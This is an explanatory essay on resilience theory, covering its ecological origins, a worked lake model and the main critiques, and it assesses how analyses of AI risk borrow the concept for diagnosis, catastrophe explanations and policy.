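# Critiques of resilience thinking and how far they apply to AI risk analysis

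## What does resilience theory say?

Resilience theory is a body of work on how systems respond to disturbance. It began in ecology, where it described how much disturbance a lake, forest or fishery can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. Researchers later extended it to regions where people and nature depend on each other, and its vocabulary spread to engineering, disaster planning and, recently, the analysis of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Some analysts warn that AI erodes the resilience of societies and ecosystems, while others design programmes to make societies resilient to AI. Critics have long called the theory vague, hard to falsify, biased toward preserving what exists and blind to power.

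How much of that criticism applies to the AI analyses depends on which parts of resilience theory they borrow. The theory includes mathematics, observations of particular lakes and forests, and a good deal of metaphor. An objection that discredits the metaphors may not affect the mathematics.

### Holling's break with equilibrium ecology

Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) write in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that in the early 1970s most ecologists expected a disturbed ecosystem to recover towards a fixed end point, called the climax. Mathematical ecologists made a similar assumption, largely because it made the calculations manageable. They found a model's equilibrium, the point at which populations stop changing, and checked whether the populations would return to it after a small disturbance.

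Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, objected that this procedure covers only what happens close to the equilibrium, while real populations are probably always in transition. In the classical predator-prey equations, populations tend to settle down either from every starting point or from none. In a more realistic simulation that Holling had built with a colleague, predators responded with a delay, stopped eating when full, and attacked some prey more than others, and prey below a minimum density failed to breed. With these details added, the populations settled only if they started inside a bounded zone. If they started outside it, the prey died out. Holling called the zone a domain of attraction (later work often calls it a basin), and he wanted ecologists to ask how easily a system leaves it.

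Several of Holling's cases came from the Great Lakes. The trout catch in Lake Michigan stayed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then fell almost to nothing by the 1950s. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. But lampreys were still scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling thought heavy fishing had already left the population so vulnerable that a small extra loss was enough to collapse it. Without the lamprey, he wrote, "it would have been something else". He inferred this after the collapse and could not test it against an unfished Lake Michigan. Lake Erie's herring were a somewhat firmer case, because they crashed in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution, and stayed scarce after fishing eased.

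Holling drew a different lesson from the spruce budworm, an insect that kills fir trees in eastern Canada. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and between them the insect was very rare. Each outbreak killed the mature fir, making room for spruce and birch that fir would otherwise have crowded out. Young fir then grew back and fed the next outbreak. The forest persists even though its populations fluctuate wildly. Holling therefore separated two properties that ecologists had treated as one. He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium quickly and with little fluctuation after a temporary disturbance, and resilience as the ability to absorb change and still persist. He argued that the budworm forest is very resilient because it is so unstable.

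This was awkward for managers of fisheries and forests. A policy that holds the catch at a constant maximum may steady the population while shrinking its domain of attraction. A rare event that the population could once have absorbed may then destroy it.

### Engineering and ecological resilience

Other ecologists kept using "resilience" for the speed of return, which Holling had called stability. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, dealt with the confusion by giving each meaning its own name. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its previous state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different regime. A regime is a state that the system's own feedbacks hold in place.

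A system can have high engineering resilience and low ecological resilience. On the semi-arid grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds grazed intensely for short periods and then moved on. The intense grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the quiet periods favoured grasses that are more productive but vulnerable to drought. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more, but a drought could now turn it into woody shrubland. Holling wrote that ecological resilience had fallen, even though engineering resilience "might be great".

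He also proposed that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably reduces its resilience. He tested this by comparing the ranges of body temperature that animals can survive. The ranges fit the rule, at about 40 degrees centigrade for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. Yet birds and mammals flourish, so tight control with a thin margin does not have to end in collapse. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, later attributed this to the strong regulation that natural selection built around the thin margin over a hundred million years, far longer than people have managed fisheries and farmland.

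The two definitions reflect a disagreement about how many stable states systems have. Speed of return is the natural thing to measure if a system has only one, but if it has several, how close it is to shifting into another state matters more.

### A lake that turns murky

A single equation is enough to make these ideas exact:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the system's condition, h is the outside pressure, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The equation is closely related to one that Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997) used for the same purpose in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*. In this example, x describes a lake, where high values mean clear water and low values mean murky water full of algae, and h falls as more phosphorus washes in from farms and sewage. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers do not describe any particular lake.

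*Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for a state to last, which apply to all equations of this type. The rate of change must be zero at that state, and it must slope downward as x increases, so that the lake moves back after a small push in either direction. At h = 0, the rate is zero at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. The slope, 1 − 3x², is −2 at x = 1 and x = −1, and +1 at x = 0. So the lake has a clear regime around x = 1 and a murky regime around x = −1. The threshold, the point beyond which a system moves to another regime instead of returning, is x = 0. The lake drifts back to clear water if x is just above zero, but becomes murky if x is just below.

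Now let phosphorus build up, so that h falls.

| | h = 0 | h = −0.3 | h ≈ −0.385 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear state | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Distance between them | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Recovery rate | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0 |

The distance between the clear state and the threshold is a measure of ecological resilience. Suppose a storm lowers x by 0.6. At h = 0 the lake drops to 0.40, still above the threshold, and recovers. At h = −0.3 the same storm takes the lake from 0.79 to 0.19, below the threshold of 0.34, and it shifts into the murky regime. Between the two cases, the margin shrinks by more than half, but the clarity of the water before the storm, which is what a visitor would notice, falls by only a fifth.

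The recovery rate measures engineering resilience, the speed at which a small disturbance fades. It equals the slope at the clear state with the sign reversed. A disturbance halves in 0.35 units of time at a rate of 2.0, and in 0.81 units at a rate of 0.86. Both kinds of resilience decline together in this equation, which has encouraged hopes of using slow recovery as a warning sign. The African pastures are a reason for caution, and Ludwig and colleagues themselves call the link between return times and resilience "not completely straightforward".

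Even ecological resilience has more than one measure. Holling suggested in 1973 picturing the system as a ball in a bowl and measuring the height from the bottom of the bowl to the lowest point of the rim. For the lake equation, that height falls by 90 per cent, from 0.25 at h = 0 to about 0.025 at h = −0.3, while the distance falls by 55 per cent. Either figure is a fair measure of how much resilience the lake has lost.

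Just beyond h = −0.385, the clear state and the threshold meet and vanish, and the lake collapses to x ≈ −1.15 without a storm. Rocha and colleagues point out that mathematicians reserve "tipping point" for a critical value of the pressure, here h = −0.385, and "threshold" for the boundary between two basins, here a value of x, although many authors use the words interchangeably. The distinction matters in practice because a lake can cross the threshold either when something pushes it or when a falling h moves the threshold up to the lake's current state.

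Suppose the farmers cut their phosphorus until h is back at 0. The lake stays murky, at x = −1, because that regime is stable too. Clear water returns only once h rises above +0.385. The lake collapsed after h fell by 0.385, but recovery requires h to rise by 0.77, twice as much. This is an example of hysteresis, in which undoing a shift takes a larger change in pressure than causing it did. If even a complete stop to the phosphorus brought h only to +0.3, phosphorus control alone could not reverse the shift. Managers would have to push x itself across the threshold, for instance by chemically locking up the phosphate already in the water, an option that Walker and colleagues discuss.

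Real lakes resemble this up to a point. According to Ludwig and colleagues, heavy phosphate loading, together with overfishing and the loss of wetlands, can turn a lake with game fish and little algae into one with few game fish and frequent blooms, and cutting the phosphate sometimes fails to reverse the change. But Holling also reported lakes that improved after towns diverted their sewage, though slowly, because nutrients had accumulated in the sediment. A slowly recovering lake can look stuck for a long time, and Pingault and Martius (2024) warn in *Resilience thinking* that telling slow recovery from a permanent shift may take decades of observation.

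### From ecosystems to social-ecological systems

From the 1990s, resilience researchers increasingly studied people and nature together, since managing a lake also means dealing with the farmers around it. A social-ecological system is the people and nature in one place or sector, analysed as a single linked system. A rangeland, for example, includes the grass, the shrubs, the cattle and the ranchers.

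The main model of change in this literature is the adaptive cycle. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006), in *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*, describe its four phases, which a forest can illustrate. During growth, resources are plentiful and young trees fill the gaps. Growth slows into conservation as the trees mature, fuel builds up on the ground, and the system becomes more tightly connected and less flexible. A fire or pest outbreak then brings release, the sudden collapse of what had accumulated. In the last phase, reorganisation, chance differences in which seeds arrive and how much rain falls help determine whether the same forest grows back or something quite different replaces it.

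Cycles of this kind run at many scales at once, from a patch of trees to a landscape or from a household to a nation. Resilience theorists call this nested set of cycles a panarchy. Collapse can spread from smaller scales to larger ones. For example, fire spreads between neighbouring patches of forest when they are all the same age, while a landscape of mixed ages stops it. Larger, slower cycles can also help smaller ones recover by preserving what they need to rebuild, such as a seed bank in a forest or long-lived institutions in a society.

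Adaptive capacity is the ability to adjust to change while remaining in the same regime. Walker and colleagues prefer the word adaptability, which they define as the capacity of people in a system to influence its resilience through deliberate management. In the lake equation, that means keeping x well away from the threshold or changing h to move the threshold further from x. Transformability is the ability to create a new kind of system when the existing one is untenable or unwanted. This amounts to writing a new equation with different variables, because no value of h can produce a new kind of system.

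Their example of transformation comes from south-eastern Zimbabwe. After many decades of cattle ranching, the land had deteriorated for livestock and the terms of trade had worsened. A severe drought in the early 1980s then pushed ranchers into a change that none of them could have made alone. They removed the cattle and fences, merged many ranches into a few wildlife conservancies, and earned their living from tourism and hunting. Autocratic national politics later set the region back, so events at the national scale overrode the regional change. Walker and colleagues admit that the line between adaptation and transformation can be "fuzzy, and subject to interpretation".

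### Mathematics, field findings and metaphor

The threshold, the shrinking margin and the hysteresis follow mathematically from the lake equation, so no observation could refute them. Observation can only settle whether a given lake or society behaves like the equation. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on which equation is chosen. A system described by dx/dt = h − x instead has one stable state, recovers at the same rate whatever the value of h, and returns fully to its earlier state once h does. Ludwig and colleagues remark that such a linear system "cannot fail us or surprise us", and they complain that much theory, including most economic theory, assumes it. The same complaint applies to an author who starts from a cubic equation and so assumes the threshold.

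The trout, the herring and the murky lakes are field findings and can be disputed like any others. Holling acknowledged in 1973 that his sample of cases was "inevitably biased", that the polluted lakes had no controls, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely. His better evidence came from deliberate manipulation. In a 17-year experiment on rangeland in the western United States, a researcher varied grazing intensity and found that once shrubs and trees were dense enough to take most of the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring back the grass. Researchers still disagree about how common such thresholds are.

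The researchers who developed the adaptive cycle call it a metaphor. Walker and colleagues wrote in 2006 that their propositions about resilience were too loosely defined to count as formal hypotheses, and they listed exceptions to the cycle, such as a bog turning into a forest without collapsing first. They hoped that later work would test the propositions and discard some. In *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later*, MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues (2022) reviewed 627 publications that cited the 2006 paper and found that 302 referred to no specific proposition. Most of those that dealt with the cycle used it to guide description. One study of collapses found that resilience had not always declined beforehand, although the cycle implies that it should.

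Panarchy is also largely a metaphor, although ecologists can observe fire spreading through an even-aged forest. The problem is that the field uses the same words for models, observations and metaphors. A threshold is a number in the lake equation and an estimate with a margin of error in a study of a real lake, but it may be a figure of speech in a sentence about a society. Rocha and colleagues likewise observe that the field's core terms have precise mathematical definitions but that later authors sometimes use them as metaphors.

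### The main objections

The oldest complaint is that resilience is vague. Liu and colleagues report more than 70 definitions in the scientific literature, and a word with that many meanings may explain very little, though this criticism does not apply to an equation whose terms are defined. A second objection is that claims of lost resilience are hard to falsify, because the loss often becomes apparent only once the system has changed, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) acknowledges in *Ecological resilience* (2016). A third is that nobody knows how to measure a country's distance from a threshold before a shock, even though that distance is easy to calculate from an equation. Some social scientists doubt that concepts developed for lakes and insects fit societies, because people have intentions and can change the rules they live by. Others see a conservative bias in treating persistence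 as success, since dictatorships and poverty also persist. Critics concerned with power add that describing a "system" as adapting hides who decides, who gains and who loses. Critics of resilience as policy argue that telling people to become more resilient can shift the duty to manage a risk from those who create or govern it to those exposed to it, which they call responsibilisation.

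## How do analyses of AI risk use the idea of resilience?

AI risk analysts use the idea of resilience in three ways. They use it to diagnose problems, claiming that AI is wearing down the resilience of a particular system, such as farming. They also use it to explain catastrophe, arguing that a loss of resilience lets many small harms lead to one large collapse. In policy, they treat resilience as a capacity that governments and companies can build so that society copes better with harm from AI.

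The lake example helps distinguish diagnosis, causal explanation and policy. Someone making a diagnosis claims only that the distance between the clear state and the threshold has shrunk. A causal explanation also needs a storm that pushes the lake over the threshold and a reason why the lake does not recover. A policy might widen the distance or speed up the cleanup after a storm. Someone can therefore accept that the distance has shrunk but doubt that a catastrophe will follow, and storing vaccines makes sense even if society has no threshold.

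### Diagnosis: AI in farming, forestry and fishing

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) examined the spread of AI, sensors and robots in farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources. The study grew out of two expert workshops in 2019. Victor Galaz was deputy director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, which works in the tradition Holling began.

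The team took its investment figures from Crunchbase, a database of companies and their funding. Investors put $8.5 billion into AI for farming, fish farming and forestry between 2007 and 2020, most of it into farming, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, a summary by one of the co-authors. The United States had the most companies, but China invested almost 3.5 times as much money. These figures show where the technology was spreading, but not whether any farm or fishery became less resilient as a result.

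One of the four risks Galaz and colleagues identify is that algorithmic bias can lead to bad advice and an unfair distribution of resources. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Increased use of AI can create new sustainability risks* (2021) gives the example of a model that suits a large industrial farm with plenty of data but misleads a smallholder in a low-income country. An anecdote from another industry offers some support for this worry. For *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed a specialist in waste-sorting robots whose team had trained a model at one plant and found that it failed at another nearby.

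The second risk is unequal access. Small farmers in poorer countries often lack the data and mobile technology that these tools need, so wealthier farmers are likely to get most of the benefit.

The third risk is cascading failures, which start small and spread through connected systems. Farms that run on sensor data often keep it in cloud storage, which attackers can breach. The Stockholm Resilience Centre points to cyberattacks in 2021 that shut down numerous meat plants in the United States. It does not mention AI playing any part in the attacks, so the example shows the danger of depending on digital systems in general. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute links cascading failures to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise from the way a complex, tightly connected system is organised.

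The last risk, a trade-off between efficiency and resilience, is much closer to Holling. Using AI to raise the output of one crop, tree or fish species may weaken the wider system. For example, farmers might choose what to plant using a model trained on sensor data about soil and growth, because following its recommendations raises yields. If the same variety does best in every field, they all end up growing it. Yields then stay high until a disease kills that variety, whereas a mixed landscape would have lost only some of its crops. The African ranchers made a similar trade when steady grazing gave them more productive grass but less protection against drought.

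Schön and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. They say resilience often relies on diversity and redundancy, which tend to look wasteful to anyone maximising short-term efficiency. An expert on food and water policy told them that a farming system becomes less resilient when it relies too heavily on any one technique. They conducted six interviews, two for each of three case studies, and present them as illustrations that cannot show how common the problem is.

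Farmers were planting single high-yielding crops long before AI, so it is hard to say how much of the trade-off is due to AI. AI may make the specialisation faster and more precise, and it may lead many farms to make the same mistake at once if they all take advice from a few models. But a lot depends on what people tell the software to maximise. One waste-robotics company tunes its robots for each customer, because some want speed and others want to recover as much material as possible. A farmer could similarly ask for a varied mix of crops and accept a lower yield, though Schön and colleagues expect market pressure to discourage this.

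Of the four risks, only this trade-off is clearly a claim about ecological resilience. Biased advice and unequal access would be unfair even in a system with no threshold, and the idea of cascades comes at least as much from the study of industrial accidents as from ecology. The evidence is also weaker than Holling's was for the Great Lakes, where the fish had actually disappeared. Galaz and colleagues call their systemic risks "possible", and Schön and colleagues accept that nobody has quantified large-scale disruption of ecosystems by AI.

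Galaz's centre has since put more weight on the benefits of AI. It helped produce *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, which Stockholm University announced in November 2025. The more than 30 experts who contributed concluded that the world must not miss the chance to use AI responsibly in sustainability research.

### Causal explanation: from small harms to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) goes beyond diagnosing a weakened system to propose the accumulative AI x-risk hypothesis, which holds that many smaller AI harms could weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse. Lost resilience explains how harms that a society could survive one at a time might add up to a catastrophe, and why the final trigger could be modest. In the lake example, the same storm was harmless when h was 0 and disastrous when h was −0.3.

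*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a similar definition for what it calls gradual loss of control. In its example, people welcome capable AI because it is useful. As its use spreads, it displaces people from paid work, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. Stopping this at the source is difficult because people want the technology, so most of the risk management has to come later, in how society integrates AI and supports those who lose their income. The definition includes a critical event that sets off the catastrophe, but the example has no obvious trigger, since people get poorer step by step. The example would also make just as much sense without the word "resilience".

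Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, contain only reinforcing feedback, where each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition to AI. This is a serious problem for an argument about resilience, because a system with only reinforcing feedback has no stable state and therefore no resilience to lose. In the system dx/dt = x, for example, x moves ever further from zero unless it starts at exactly zero.

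Kasirzadeh could reply that democratic institutions, markets and social trust keep society stable, and that her hypothesis describes AI weakening them. That would address the mathematical point, but not Jedlička's complaint that society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

### Policy: resilience as a capacity to build

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) devotes a section to societal resilience. The report defines a resilient society as one that can resist harm from general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many different tasks, and can absorb, recover from and adapt to the harm that still occurs. It sorts resilience measures by these four functions, although one measure can serve several.

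| Risk | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Screening of DNA orders | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Stronger international biosecurity rules |
| Cyberattacks | Multi-factor login, regular checks for weaknesses | Isolation of infected systems while backups keep running | Restoration from offline backups | Incident reporting, incentives for better security |
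| Fake media and manipulation | Media literacy, disclosure of synthetic content | Real-time detection and labelling | Corrections and public notices | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |
| Job losses | Monitoring of at-risk occupations | Unemployment insurance, training partnerships | Reskilling | Lifelong learning |

Bengio and colleagues treat these measures as one layer of defence in depth, the use of several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Suppose someone tries to make a pathogen with help from AI. The developer's safeguards may stop the model from helping. If they fail, a DNA supplier may refuse the order. If the pathogen is still made and released, early detection and stored vaccines can limit the outbreak. Bengio and colleagues argue that society needs the later layers because technical safeguards can fail once a model is in use, and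 because some risks appear only when AI systems interact with each other or with institutions that no developer controls.

They judge current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI risks, and the examples in the table come from risks that did not involve AI. That experience is probably more useful for some AI risks than for others. Quarantine should work in much the same way whether or not AI helped make the pathogen, but lessons in spotting fake images may go out of date as the fakes improve.

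Weakness in one sector can also undo preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. AI can strengthen or weaken resilience. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but attackers can use similar tools to find flaws before defenders do.

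Resilience is also hard to fund because its benefits are spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has offered up to £4 million in total grants for protecting societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience. Bengio and colleagues still consider the known funding small compared with investment in AI. Private investment in generative AI alone reached $33.9 billion in 2024.

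AI safety researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities made societal resilience a research area of its own. Their 2025 agenda had covered assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling those systems after release. They added resilience as a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They considered it essential for models whose weights anyone can download, since developers cannot take the weights back after release.

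The Singapore consensus recommends three kinds of research. The first would find better ways to monitor where AI systems run and who uses them, including inside AI companies, where outsiders see little. The second would help society respond to incidents, for example by designing shared reporting systems like those through which rival aircraft makers pool accident data. The third would develop identity credentials, reputation systems and other rules for AI agents that act online with little supervision. The contributors acknowledge that resilience improves with practice but that there are few chances to practise, so they recommend learning from today's smaller harms before larger ones arrive.

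### Ecology and disaster planning

The policy work mostly takes its idea of resilience from disaster planning. *Resilience*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines it as the ability of a system, community or society to "resist, absorb, accommodate, adapt to, transform and recover from" a hazard. That list includes all four of the verbs Bengio and colleagues use. The research they cite in support also comes largely from disaster management, public health, infrastructure and system safety.

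Disaster planners have borrowed from several fields. *Disaster Risk Resilience* (Graveline and Germain, 2022) lists an ecological definition from Holling, a social-ecological one that stresses self-organisation and learning, and one from engineering and the physical sciences that includes the speed of return to equilibrium. UNDRR's definition calls for recovery in a "timely and efficient manner" and for restoring basic structures and functions, which is close to engineering resilience. A hospital that restores its computers from a backup is recovering in this sense. Its managers need to know what normal service looks like and how quickly they can return to it, but not whether the hospital has a second stable state.

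The diagnosis by Galaz and colleagues comes more clearly from ecology. They list "social-ecological systems" among their keywords, and their trade-off between efficiency and resilience repeats an argument Holling made about fisheries and rangelands. Kasirzadeh describes her method as systems analysis, but her hypothesis about whole societies has the same structure as the lake example. In both, the margin for absorbing shocks shrinks until a small one causes irreversible change.

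An objection to one use of resilience may therefore not apply to another. If societies do not have thresholds like those of lakes, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is weakened, but a vaccine stockpile is just as useful. The analysis by Galaz and colleagues would be weakened less than Kasirzadeh's, because farms, forests and fisheries are at least partly ecosystems. An objection to restoring the previous state of affairs applies more directly to disaster planning than to Holling's work, because Holling did not think a system had to return to equilibrium to persist.

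In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) trace the concept of resilience to Holling and take their definition from social-ecological research, partly to keep the term from becoming an "empty buzzword". They adapt the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, a set of indicators first tried out on a country, to judge how companies that deploy AI agents affect society's resilience. The contributions they look for include monitoring tools that reveal failures early, customer support during incidents and limits on using agents in critical settings. None of these depends on society having a threshold beyond which it shifts into a different state, so an objection to Holling's ecology would leave most of their assessment intact.

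## Is "resilience" too vague to be useful?

Simons and colleagues can keep Holling's word "resilience" after dropping his concept of a threshold. This strengthens an old complaint that if using the word no longer commits people to any particular idea, an argument that relies on it may prove nothing.

In *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, Brand and Jax (2007) sorted the definitions they found in sustainability research into ten types. They ordered the types by how normative each is, meaning how far it includes a judgement about what is good.

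| Group | Type | What "resilience" means |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, from ecology | Original ecological | Persistence of a system's relationships through disturbance |
| | Extended ecological | How much disturbance a system absorbs before different processes control it |
| | Systemic-heuristic | A property that rises and falls over the adaptive cycle |
| | Operational | Resilience of a named thing to a named disturbance |
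| Descriptive, from social science | Sociological | Ability of communities to cope with outside stress |
| | Ecological-economic | Ability to withstand shocks and still allocate resources efficiently |
| Mixed | Ecosystem services | Capacity of an ecosystem to keep supplying what people want from it |
| | Social-ecological | Capacity of people and nature together to absorb shocks, or a whole approach to studying them |
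| Normative | Metaphorical | Flexibility over the long term |
| | Sustainability-related | Long-term upkeep of natural capital, the stock of soil, water and living things people depend on |

A lake choked with algae can be highly resilient under the definitions at the top, because it stays murky despite attempts to clean it, but it is a failure of resilience under the definition at the bottom. Brand and Jax thought that a looser meaning helps people from different disciplines talk to each other and to practitioners, but risks making the concept less clear and less useful in practice.

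Definitions written for AI vary in the same way. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) starts from a sociological definition, the ability of groups or communities to cope with external stresses. It then divides resilience into coping, adaptive and transformative capacity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the four verbs from Bengio and colleagues but adds "identify" before them.

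The choice of definition can change how we judge the same outcome. Suppose AI takes over most office work, and a country replaces wages with another way of distributing income. The country has shown great resilience if the term includes transformative capacity, but in Holling's sense the old regime wasn't resilient enough to survive the change.

### The objection in three premises

The complaint about vagueness is more serious when someone states it as an argument:

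1. "Resilience" has several meanings, and a system can be resilient in one of them without being resilient in another.
2. Authors move between these meanings in the course of an argument without saying so.
3. If a key word changes its meaning partway through an argument, the conclusion does not follow.

Therefore many conclusions about resilience do not follow from the reasons their authors give.

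It is easy to switch between two meanings of "resilient" in the middle of an argument. For example, someone might argue that AI makes the grid more resilient because it helps engineers restore electricity faster after a fault, that a resilient grid can take a bigger shock without collapsing, and that a grid using AI can therefore take a bigger shock. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "resilient" means quick to recover in the first claim and able to withstand a large shock in the second. A grid might recover from ordinary faults in minutes and still fail completely if someone attacks the software that all its operators share.

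The African rangelands example shows that a system can be resilient in one sense but not in another, and the third premise is elementary logic. The argument therefore depends on whether authors switch between senses.

Strunz (2011), in *Is conceptual vagueness an asset?*, calls a word polysemous if its meanings are related but easy to tell apart, and vague if they overlap so much that readers struggle to separate them. Much technical work on resilience is only polysemous. One group of economists studying salty soils in south-east Australia defined resilience as the distance between the groundwater table and the level at which salt ruins the land. Another group defined a system as resilient to a particular disturbance if it is still in the same domain of attraction afterwards. Readers are unlikely to confuse these definitions, because the first gives a distance and the second a yes or no.

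Strunz found vagueness in "resilience thinking", the broader outlook that developed around social-ecological systems. Some writers treat adaptive capacity as one part of resilience, while others treat resilience as one part of adaptiveness. Some reserve adaptive capacity for people, but another attributes it to ecosystems with a diversity of species. But these are mostly disagreements between writers, and a writer who sticks to one usage can still argue validly.

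*Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) is a clearer case of switching between meanings of "resilience". It adopts the term as a "boundary concept" to link complexity science with AI governance. It first describes resilience as the ability of states, institutions and networks to withstand disruption and keep their core functions, and later as a design principle for regulation. When it turns to actual laws, it announces a "resilience analysis", which in complexity science means changing a model's parameters or assumptions to see whether a result still holds.

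But when Ilcic and colleagues compare AI rules in Europe, the United States and China, they change no parameters. They describe the laws, call the European Union's AI Act a step forward for the resilience of "the whole AI ecosystem", and call the American shift towards deregulation a setback for global resilience. Their reasons concern transparency, accountability and international cooperation. Those may be good reasons to prefer the European law, but Ilcic and colleagues did not get them from the test they announced.

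### Can a loose concept be an advantage?

One reply is that resilience works as a boundary object, a concept loose enough for several disciplines to share while each uses it in its own way. An ecologist, a hospital manager and a software engineer would probably never agree on a definition, but they might still discuss resilience usefully and find that all three worry about systems with no spare capacity.

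Strunz accepts that vague concepts can prompt new ideas and help people work on a practical problem before they know exactly what the question is. But he also cites the sociologist Max Weber, who held that only a precisely defined concept shows where it stops applying. When a concept is broad enough to fit everything, researchers can be tempted to think it explains everything. Strunz concludes that the right balance between vagueness and precision depends on the kind of work.

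Brand and Jax proposed that ecologists keep a precise, descriptive concept of resilience that they can measure and apply, while a looser concept serves conversation across disciplines. This is sensible as long as nobody uses findings about the precise concept to support claims about the loose one. For example, a measured threshold in a lake doesn't support a claim about the resilience of democracy just because the word "resilience" is used for both.

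The looser concept also may not produce much conversation between fields. Baggio, Brown and Hellebrandt (2015), in *Boundary object or bridging concept?*, mapped which papers on resilience cite each other. They found some shared understanding across disciplines, but most papers cited only work in their own field. Researchers can learn from other fields without citing them, but frequent borrowing should produce more citations between fields than the study found.

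*Interrogating resilience* (Davidson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2016) argues that the term's vagueness does most harm in policy. Officials may use the same language to mean different things, so they never agree on common goals and cannot tell whether they are making progress. The review also found that the meanings were beginning to converge. Disaster researchers, for example, had long focused on resisting a shock and returning to normal, but they paid more attention to adaptation after Hurricane Katrina exposed the limits of that approach in New Orleans.

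The boundary-object defence therefore works best at the start of a project. It can justify putting "resilience" in the name of a workshop or a grant programme. But to recommend that a government buy one thing instead of another, the participants need to agree on what the purchase should achieve.

### Resilience of what, to what, for whom?

The other reply is to accept the objection and try to fix the problem. In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) proposed that anyone assessing resilience should specify "of what to what", meaning which state of the system they want to know about and which disturbances it faces. Writing down both answers makes it harder for an author to change them later without readers noticing.

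Their study of sheep country in New South Wales shows how much the first answer matters. Heavy grazing and the end of Aboriginal burning turned grassland into lasting shrubland, and wool production fell, so the wool business was not very resilient to heavy grazing. But goats eat shrubs, and within about a decade rising demand for goat meat raised the price of a goat from almost nothing to more than that of a sheep. Some ranchers switched to goats. Livestock farming as a whole was therefore more resilient than wool production on the same land.

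Carpenter and colleagues also asked for a time scale for any claim about resilience. Iron axes helped early farming societies survive by letting them clear forest and grow more food, but eventually they had cleared so much that leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. The area under study matters too. A district may survive a drought because the state sends supplies, but if many districts need the same help, the state itself may be in trouble.

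Urban researchers later added the question of who benefits. *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?* (Meerow and Newell, 2016) lists the full set of questions in its title. *Defining urban resilience* (2016), which they wrote with a third author, offers a flexible definition that could serve as a boundary object, provided anyone applying it answers those questions for the case at hand. On this view, the shared definition can stay loose as long as it is made precise each time it is applied.

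Requiring analysts to name the disturbance has a drawback, because part of the appeal of resilience is that it is supposed to give some protection against shocks nobody has foreseen. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to produce risks of that kind. For these, an analyst may be able to name only a broad class of disturbance, such as any event that cuts off a hospital's computers. The analyst should still say what they want to protect, and for whom.

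### Spear phishing: one word, two purchases

Spear phishing is fraud that uses a message written for one particular person, often to steal a password. Tailoring each message by hand is slow, but language models can do it quickly. Suppose a hospital wants to become more resilient to spear phishing and can afford only one improvement. The figures below are invented.

The hospital has ten departments on one network, so an attacker with a single stolen password can lock all its computers. Restoring them takes 20 days. The hospital must close if four or more departments are down at once. It could buy better offline backups, which would cut restoration to four days. Or it could divide the network so that each stolen password affects only one department, although restoration would still take 20 days.

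| | One stolen password | Five stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Better backups | Whole hospital closed for 4 days | Whole hospital closed for 4 days |
| Divided network | One department down for 20 days, the rest open | Hospital probably closed for 20 days |

A hospital choosing between buying backups and dividing its network should buy the backups if "resilience" means engineering resilience, because they would help it return to normal faster after an attack. If the word means ecological resilience, the hospital should divide the network, so that attackers would have to succeed against four departments instead of one to close the hospital.

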